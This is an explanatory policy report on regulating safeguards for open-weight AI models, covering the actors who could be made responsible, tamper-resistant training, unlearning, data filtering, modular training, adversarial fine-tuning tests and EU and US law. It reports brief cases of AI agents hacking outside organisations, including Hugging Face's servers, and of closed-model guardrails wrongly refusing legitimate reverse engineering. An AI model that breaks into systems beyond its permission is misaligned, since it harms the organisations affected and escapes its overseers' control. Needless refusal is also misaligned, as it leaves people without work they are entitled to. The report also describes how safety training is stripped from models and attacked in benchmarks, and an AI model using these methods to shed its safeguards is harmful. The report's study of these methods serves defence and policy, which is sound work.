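# Regulating safeguards for open-weight AI: developers, hosting platforms, API providers and licensees

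## What are open-weight models, and who could be made responsible for safeguards?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers to questions. Anyone who has the weights and a program to load them can run the model on their own machine, alter it and pass it on without asking the developer, who will usually not find out.

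Companies that keep a model's weights private control access to it. They screen requests, look for abuse and close accounts. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control, so a government that wants safeguards on an open-weight model has to choose whom to make responsible for them. There are four main candidates. The developer trains the model. A hosting platform, such as the websites Hugging Face and Civitai, stores the files and offers them for download. An API provider runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. A licensee, usually a business, uses the model under the developer's licence terms.

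The choice matters more as the models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Moonshot says K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models at particular tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

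### Open-weight, open-source and closed

People often call these models "open source", but the label mostly does not fit. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the code used to train the model and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most developers of downloadable models supply neither.

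Kimi K3's licence alone would disqualify it as open source. Companies that sell access to models and have revenue above 20 million US dollars over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives Moonshot credit for consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials. CBS News describes Kimi as both open-weight and open-source. The label can have legal consequences. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the European Union's 2024 product liability directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but applies in full to open-weight models inside a commercial offering.

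"Closed" models also differ in how much access they allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a scale that begins with models no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next come models available only through an app, then those available through an API, then those with an API that lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. After these come models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and finally models whose developers also publish data and code. For safeguards, the distinction that matters is between fine-tuning through an API and downloading the weights, because a model offered only through an API stays under the developer's control.

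### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem.

OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that OpenAI cannot roll back this model in the same way, and that people were downloading it from Hugging Face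 more than 3 million times a month.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but was able to comply, which it did by removing access for every customer. If the weights had been public, the same order could have stopped Anthropic's own service but not the copies people had already downloaded.

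A hosting platform can delete its copy of a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual malicious users. More motivated users look for a copy elsewhere or already have one. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A model-level safeguard lies in the weights themselves. Suppose a developer removes texts about dangerous pathogens before training begins. The finished model then lacks that knowledge wherever it runs, and everyone who downloads the file gets the gap along with the rest. (Trained refusals are model-level safeguards too, though people who retrain a model can often strip them out.)

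A service-level safeguard runs outside the model, on the servers of whoever provides access to it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that its staff could study attempts to get past the model's protections. It also used monitoring meant to detect and shut down successful attacks. Both measures depend on every request passing through machines that Anthropic or its partners control.

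Some developers publish a filter alongside their weights, often a second, smaller model, called a guard model, that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Even when it comes in the same download, the filter is a service-level safeguard, because it works only if whoever runs the main model chooses to run it too. Casper and colleagues describe tools of this kind as trivial to disable. Tse and colleagues still see some use in guard models for preventing accidental misuse, deterring unsophisticated users and giving other companies a starting point for their own protections. A legislature that requires developers to ship a guard model should expect roughly these limited benefits.

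### An invented model and its chain of users

Calder-1 is a hypothetical model that resembles real releases. Its developer, Calder Labs, publishes it in two sizes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The large version needs a rack of specialised servers. The small version has 20 billion parameters, and a compressed copy is about 10 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming computer.

Before release, Calder Labs filters its training data and trains both versions to refuse harmful requests. It then uploads the weights with a guard model, a licence that lists forbidden uses, and a model card (a page describing the model and its limits). The card can inform people who later use or adapt the model, but it cannot settle who is responsible for what, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues. Calder Labs has full control of the model until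 the upload. Afterwards, it learns how the model is used from download counts, complaints and public forums. On its own paid API, however, it can still filter and monitor use like any closed developer.

The hosting platform knows which account uploaded the files. It can delete them, hide them from search, or require a login before download, but it cannot see what happens on the machine they are downloaded to. Some platforms also let visitors run a model on the site, and they can see as much of that use as an API provider can.

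API providers quickly offer new open-weight models. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for API services, most of them at Moonshot's own price. If the same happened with Calder-1, each provider would see the requests it handled and could block a customer, but a customer who disliked one provider's filters could switch to another at no extra cost.

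Pellworth, a company that makes legal-drafting software, licenses Calder-1 and fine-tunes it on contracts. This makes Pellworth a modifier as well as a licensee, and its version is a derivative model. Pellworth may have unintentionally weakened the model's refusals, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can erode them. Pellworth sees how its customers use the product and can add filters suited to legal work.

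Last, an individual downloads the small version, skips the guard model and runs Calder-1 offline at home. This is self-hosting, and so is a company renting bare servers and loading the weights itself. The home user needs no skill to get a model without refusals because, as Tse and colleagues stress, a single capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the result for everyone else. CBS News reports that a search of Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual term for such copies, brings up more than 8,000 models.

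| Actor | What it can change | What it can see of the use | What it can withdraw | How easily a regulator can find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Calder Labs) | Training data, refusals, licence terms and release date; nothing in copies already downloaded | Traffic on its own API; otherwise download counts and public reports | Its own API and official upload | Easily, though it may be abroad |
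| Hosting platform | Which files it lists, and on what conditions people may download them | Uploaders' accounts and download counts; nothing after the download | Its own copy | Easily if it is a large platform; less so if it is a small mirror site |
| API provider | Filters, monitoring, customer checks, and the copy it runs | Requests and answers on its servers | Access for one customer or for all of its customers | Fairly easily, because it sells a service and bills for it |
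| Licensee (Pellworth) | Its own copy of the weights and the filters in its product | Its own customers' use | Its own product | Fairly easily one at a time, but there may be thousands |
| Self-hosting individual | Everything in their own copy | Only their own use | Only their own copy | Hardly at all, unless the harm itself leads back to them |

None of the four options directly constrains an individual who self-hosts a model. On paper that person is a licensee bound by Calder Labs' terms, but nobody is in a position to notice a breach. The only safeguards that affect the home computer are those that others put in place earlier: Calder Labs' omissions from the training data, refusals that no modifier has removed, and a platform's decision to take down the worst derivatives. Rules for the big cloud companies do not cover this person either, and *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that a regime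 aimed only at those companies would leave open-weight deployment ungoverned.

Home users still rely on shared file formats, conversion scripts and loading programs, according to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the software that people use to run models locally. It describes Hugging Face as close to an "obligatory passage point". This gives a regulator some indirect leverage, but a home user has to go through Hugging Face only once. The large Calder-1 is also too big for most people to run at home, so a hobbyist who wants it will probably rent it from an API provider, which can apply filters. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

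### The Partnership on AI map

In July 2024, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published an early case for looking beyond developers. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, drew on a workshop held that April with the code-hosting site GitHub. They observed that policy discussion usually focused on "model providers", their term for developers, and often overlooked hosting services, application developers and "adapters", the companies and individuals who fine-tune models.

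Their map lists eight kinds of actor, in order: suppliers of computing power, suppliers of data, model providers, hosting services, adapters, application developers, distribution platforms (such as app stores and social networks) and users. Firms that test and evaluate models work at several stages. The main example is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. A model developer can screen such material out of the training data, and developers and adapters can add content filters. A hosting service can act against models tailored to produce it, an application developer can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse, and a social network can limit the spread of the images.

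The workshop also produced 15 measures and assigned each to the actors best placed to carry it out. Only hosting services are responsible for moderating the models on their platforms. Hosting services and application developers are both responsible for penalizing breaches of terms of use. The workshop did not assign this task to model developers, which makes sense given how little they can see of how their models are used. Srikumar and colleagues also acknowledge that hosts rely on logins for enforcement, so they have more control over people who upload models than over those who download them.

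The map is a guide to good practice. Its assignments record an "initial workshop consensus", and several cells contain question marks. It also has no separate category for API providers. Companies that serve a model to other developers count as application developers, while Civitai, which lets visitors run models, counts as a hosting service. A statute needs to distinguish more clearly between companies that only store Calder-1 and companies that run it, because the former cannot do everything the latter can. Later work has kept the map's basic idea. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, gives developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users separate stages in its own map of AI policy. Tse and colleagues cite the 2024 map and argue that once the weights are released, customer checks and monitoring depend mainly on distribution platforms and downstream deployers.

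### Four tests for a rule

A rule requiring API providers to filter requests covers people who use Calder-1 through an API but not those who run it on their own computers, so the rule's value depends on how much of the harm comes from API users. It also depends on how much harm the model adds. If a search engine or an older model gives the same help, blocking that help from Calder-1 prevents little harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the added part "marginal risk" and warns that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one.

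Evasion is a separate problem, because someone may upload a stripped copy of Calder-1 again under another name or on another site after a platform deletes it. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. Restrictions can also push use to places that are harder to monitor, and *Beyond Training* cites a warning that limits on access to open-weight models only move the risk elsewhere unless governments also control the hardware.

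A rule is enforceable only if someone can detect a breach and find a defendant whom a court can reach. Calder Labs' licence is hard to enforce because home use is invisible and, as Srikumar and colleagues note, usually only the rightsholder or its agent can bring a claim. Companies that make money from the model are better targets. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls liability for commercial distributors a partial but meaningful lever. It would not cover a hobbyist who gives away a copy with its safeguards removed.

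Restricting open-weight models would also affect lawful users. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because, CBS News reports, the guardrails on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. A hospital may also want an open-weight model so that it can keep patient records on its own machines, and speakers of a minority language may depend on a fine-tuned model that no large company would build.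 If every platform removed Calder-1, new users like these would have to look elsewhere, while anyone who had already saved a copy could keep using it.

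## Which safeguards survive once anyone can modify the weights?

Trained refusals are the most familiar model-level safeguard and the easiest to remove. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using freely available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered a question that the original had refused, about the lethal dose of a poison. The newspaper and the AI safety group Alice also tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 that had already lost its guardrails. It answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code to steal credit-card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse. The ten-minute figure applies only to Llama, although the headline of The Irish Times' reprint, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), suggests that both companies' models were altered equally fast.

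The software's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models.

Refusal training is fragile because it changes how a model responds but leaves most of what it knows in place. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 policy paper from Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, cites research showing that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer.

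Other open-weight models are vulnerable too, not just Llama 3.3. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. It scored answers from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied with harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores somewhat. Early tests found two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, just as vulnerable.

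The limit on lost ability matters if a rule adopts this test. Without the limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's general score from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded may agree to every request and still be little help to a criminal.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's refusals harder to remove. The developer simulates an attacker who makes a small harmful change to the weights, measures how much bad behaviour returns, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack achieves less. The developer repeats this cycle many times, using a second training objective to protect the model's ordinary abilities.

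*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes one version of this defence as an optimisation problem. The developer looks for weights that minimise the maximum harmful ability an attacker could restore by changing them, up to a fixed size of change. Real attackers can exceed that limit, which helps explain why the defence works against small changes but fails against larger ones.

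Hossain and colleagues tested a well-known method of this type, called TAR, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. Even before any attack, it also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18, partly because the model stopped giving answers in the requested format. The team then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks.

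Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. One defence, after careful tuning, cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but on another model the score fell only to 0.41. Such a defence could help a firm like Pellworth, which might weaken Calder-1's refusals by accident, but it would not stop someone trying to remove them.

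Developers' figures for these methods need independent checking. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers usually break the best methods within several hundred training steps.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. The developer collects texts the model should forget and texts it should retain, then trains the model to do badly on the first set and as well as before on the second. Some methods scramble the model's internal activity whenever a forbidden topic comes up.

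So far these methods mostly hide knowledge. The survey describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the several well-known methods tested prevented the model from relearning biological and chemical weapons knowledge once the testers had tuned their attack properly.

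Newer unlearning methods try to resist relearning attacks. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes one that also targets the less prominent parts of a model's internal representations. The paper tests it only against relearning, not against cleverly worded prompts or the recovery of knowledge through model compression. It warns that practitioners may wrongly treat unlearning as a complete guarantee.

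### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering the training data avoids having to remove knowledge from a model later, because the model never learns it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and withheld texts on dual-use biology (research that could serve both medicine and weapons) from some of them.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two. More than 91% of the main training set passes this stage. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, can then check the remaining documents and remove those it classifies as dangerous. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklisted terms. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for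 training.

The filtered models scored around chance on one form of a test of weapons-related biology, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of biology texts it had withheld, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the unlearning methods did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the unlearning but left the filtered models unchanged.

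Running 10,000 steps costs very little, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining those texts to be the main obstacle. The collection they used and its tests together cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the collection contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They concede that nobody yet knows how much effort it would take to produce an effective collection of dangerous texts.

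An experiment by Maiwald and colleagues shows that leaving data out of training gives little protection when that data is easy to get. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, excluding viral ones. The exclusion made the larger models markedly worse on viral proteins but barely affected their performance on others. Retraining the largest model on the missing sequences, which are in a public database, restored its performance for $47 to $79.

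In their results, retroviruses accounted for most of the lost performance, while the largest model lost almost none of its ability to predict the effects of mutations in the virus family that includes influenza. A regulator who checked only the average score could approve a filter that missed the pathogen of most concern.

Some data filters have no visible effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an older filter for weapons-related material and roughly halved several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology tests. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that a filter's details matter a great deal, and complain that developers rarely publish them.

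More precise filters may help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because models can pick up knowledge from short passages in harmless texts. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. Filtering also held up ten times better against hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

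In the Financial Times report, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago worried that filtered models could lack the knowledge to recognise malicious use. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which is some evidence against this. It is unknown whether that result holds for real weapons knowledge in a far larger model.

Filters also make mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they struggle with the many languages of internet text and with material that is harmful only in some contexts.

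### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtered models can still use facts supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. The filter had removed facts but left the reading and reasoning skills that make a model useful, so a user could supply the missing facts, or a web-search tool could do so automatically. One of the unlearning methods blocked this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

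Researchers disagree about how much this weakens filtering. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues reply that human experts search far better than novices, and that a model with expert knowledge may too. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

Thinking Machines hypothesizes that filtering training data suits biology because much of the field's dangerous knowledge consists of particular findings that a model learns from specific documents and cannot easily work out by reasoning. Its examples are protocols, reagents and experimental conditions. The company cautions that a strong enough model might still rediscover what the filter removed.

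In cybersecurity, finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in, and both depend on a general ability to read and write code. A developer who removed all training material on these skills would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. Wallace and colleagues offer indirect support: when they trained gpt-oss to hack, it mostly failed because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily, which are general weaknesses. Progress on ordinary computer work would probably correct them, even if the training data included nothing on hacking.

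Filtering training data also does little to prevent toxic language or a general willingness to help with harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these tendencies don't depend on precise knowledge and can arise from almost any data.

### Putting a capability in a removable part

Modular training lets a model learn dangerous material but is meant to keep it in one part of the network. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic, describes adding small modules to the model's layers, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, the main network and the virology module both run, but only the module learns from the text every time. The main network learns from it only part of the time. On ordinary texts, the main network always learns, and a random module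 is sometimes active so that the model learns to work with or without it. To remove virology, the developer deletes its module.

The team tried this on a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module weakened the model in that subject about as much as filtering would have, with little effect on other subjects. Tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters gave similar results. Labelling errors also did less damage than they did with filtering. When half of the labels were missing, modular training suppressed the unwanted subjects much better.

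One training run can also produce several versions of a model. Calder Labs could publish Calder-1 without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through its API. In July 2026, Anthropic cited the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

The evidence is still limited. The simulated attacker had about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the ability. They measured how well the models predicted text, so a good result for cybersecurity shows that a model had become worse at predicting research papers on the subject, but gives little evidence of whether it could break into a computer. They have not tested how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, affects the separation. They also accept that perhaps no method can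 cleanly separate overlapping abilities.

| Method | Model size in main test | Attack | Result | Effect on useful abilities | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Up to 8 billion parameters | Nine types of attack | All 21 models became much more harmful | Little | Come off in minutes |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | 8 billion | The same nine types | Worst score fell by 0.12 | General score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 | Full-strength fine-tuning |
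| Unlearning (activity scrambling) | 6.9 billion | Up to 300 million tokens | Gave way more than ten times sooner than filtering | Little | Even harmless fine-tuning |
| Data filtering | 6.9 billion | Up to 300 million tokens | Resisted longest | None seen | Documents the user supplies; cheap retraining with the right data |
| Modular training | 800 million | About 0.5 million tokens | Close to filtering | Little | Overlapping skills; larger attacks untested |

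### Testing the model an attacker could make

Because all of these safeguards can fail, a developer needs to know what the model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version it could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it in biology, with access to web browsing, and in hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

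The altered model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did slightly better on average than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The extra training barely improved its hacking, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model fell short of the company's "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

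This kind of test gives a minimum estimate of the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison with those models is uneven. The findings on hacking quickly became outdated. Thinking Machines notes that by April 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance.

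Few developers have published comparable tests. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with reported results from hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported testing its Inkling models this way and finding that they gave no meaningful new help with weapons or hacking. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own standard without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

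### Releasing access in stages

Laboratory tests cannot show what thousands of real users will attempt. Thinking Machines therefore proposes widening access in stages. A small group gets API access first, then the public does, under monitoring. A fine-tuning API adds a stage between ordinary API access and open weights. Vetted researchers may study the model's internals, and security teams get time to fix weaknesses. The developer publishes the weights last, if the evidence supports it.

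The fine-tuning stage would be the most informative for Calder-1, because customers would be modifying the model while Calder Labs could still withdraw it. The stage also has risks, since each expansion of access reaches more potential attackers. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest here because it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker.

Casper and colleagues discuss another intermediate step, in which users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on a server. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and the constant exchange of data slows the model down.

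### Which duties could a regulator test?

A law that required Calder-1's refusals to remain after release would effectively ban open weights, because no developer could comply. So would a law that required developers to guarantee that unlearned knowledge can never return, or that the model will not use dangerous documents its user supplies. Marks on AI-generated content raise a similar problem when they depend on a separate program that users can switch off.

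A duty to test the modified model is realistic. It could let an independent team use a fixed amount of computing, perhaps 1,000 hours on a specified chip, to fine-tune Calder-1 for harmful tasks. Any resulting version whose general test score was no more than 10% below the original's would have to stay under a set limit on specified tests of dangerous ability. Calder Labs could pass by filtering its data, by removing a module or because the model was never that capable. A pass would show only that this team failed with this amount of computing, so the regulator would have to update the attacks regularly. The limit should be absolute rather than relative to models already available, because small increases can add up across releases.

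A rule on data filtering needs similar wording. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had filtered gpt-oss's training data, although the effect was hard to find. A better rule would require developers to disclose what they removed and to show that the model meets a set score on secret questions about each major threat, before and after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. For now it should cover biology and perhaps chemistry, but not hacking. It could apply only to future models, since filtering the data cannot change a finished model unless the developer trains it again.

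A regulator could also require that safeguards survive fine-tuning on harmless data, which would protect businesses like Pellworth from removing them by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, the models trained on filtered data passed such a test, but the unlearning methods failed it. Modular training is too new for a regulator to require.

Staged release is only partly ready to become law. An inspector can check whether Calder Labs offered monitored access for 90 days and let outside testers fine-tune the model, but nobody has settled which findings should stop the developer from releasing the weights. Thinking Machines says it is still working on those conditions, so a legislature acting now would have to set them itself.

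## What must developers do before releasing weights?

Among European and US laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to test a model before they publish its weights, and it does so only for the largest models. California's law mainly requires disclosure, as New York's will from January 2027. The US federal government runs a voluntary review that excludes open-weight models, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would go further.

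### What the EU's open-source exemption removes

The AI Act covers developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Guidelines from July 2025 set the usual threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³ training operations, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

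Releasing a model under an open-source licence removes the documentation duties but leaves the copyright ones, as CSIS's *DeepSeek* explains. According to the preamble to the Act, this is because publishing a model reveals much about it, but not necessarily what data went into it. The exemption also means that a developer outside the EU need not appoint a representative there.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires some commercial users to obtain a separate licence. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify because its licence requires a separate agreement.

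The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then produce the documentation that the exemption had waived, evaluate the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

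The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. According to the preamble, early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because compliance may be harder to secure after publication.

A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The small Calder-1, which people can run at home, has 20 billion parameters. If Calder Labs trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training used about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is enough to make it a general-purpose model, but with a qualifying licence Calder Labs would have to provide only the copyright policy and the data summary. If the large version has 300 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, it used about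 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and Calder Labs would have to meet the full set of duties.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter has no separate rules for open-weight models and does not forbid their release, but several of its measures depend on how a developer plans to distribute the model.

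Safeguards must be robust enough for the chosen release method, and the Code lists fine-tuning attacks among the pressures they should withstand. As the tests of trained refusals showed, a developer that publishes weights can hardly meet this standard with refusals alone. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data and widening access in stages, withholding the weights at first. For monitoring after release, it suggests watching public forums and software repositories, which a developer can do without seeing users' requests. The developer must protect the weights from theft only until it publishes them.

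Signatories also promise to release a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, although the AI Office can question them. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, companies that don't sign the Code must show compliance in another way and may face more requests for information and model access.

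### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act also lets it restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal or recall. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* notes.

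For an open-weight model, these powers are strongest before publication. The Commission could order Calder Labs to take down its official upload and close its European API, but a recall would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The open-source exemption does not cover those summaries, so open-weight developers could receive such requests too. The Act also lets businesses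 that build on a model complain to the AI Office, which can prompt further inquiries. Pellworth could do so if Calder Labs withheld required documentation.

In October the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). This matters for open-weight models because, if the Act's duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market, the Commission has less time to act before the weights are public.

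The AI Office also has few staff for this work. According to an Agence Europe headline, 40 of its 140 staff members work on AI safety. EuroProspects argues that regulators cannot independently verify what open-source developers tell them, and that unchecked self-assessments will accumulate. The AI Office's power to evaluate models directly partly addresses this. That power is easy to use for open-weight models because the office can download the weights, but by then the model has already been released.

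### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new model, all of them must publish a report covering its intended uses and restrictions. "Large" developers, with more than 500 million US dollars in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must summarise their risk assessments for each new model. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

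Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

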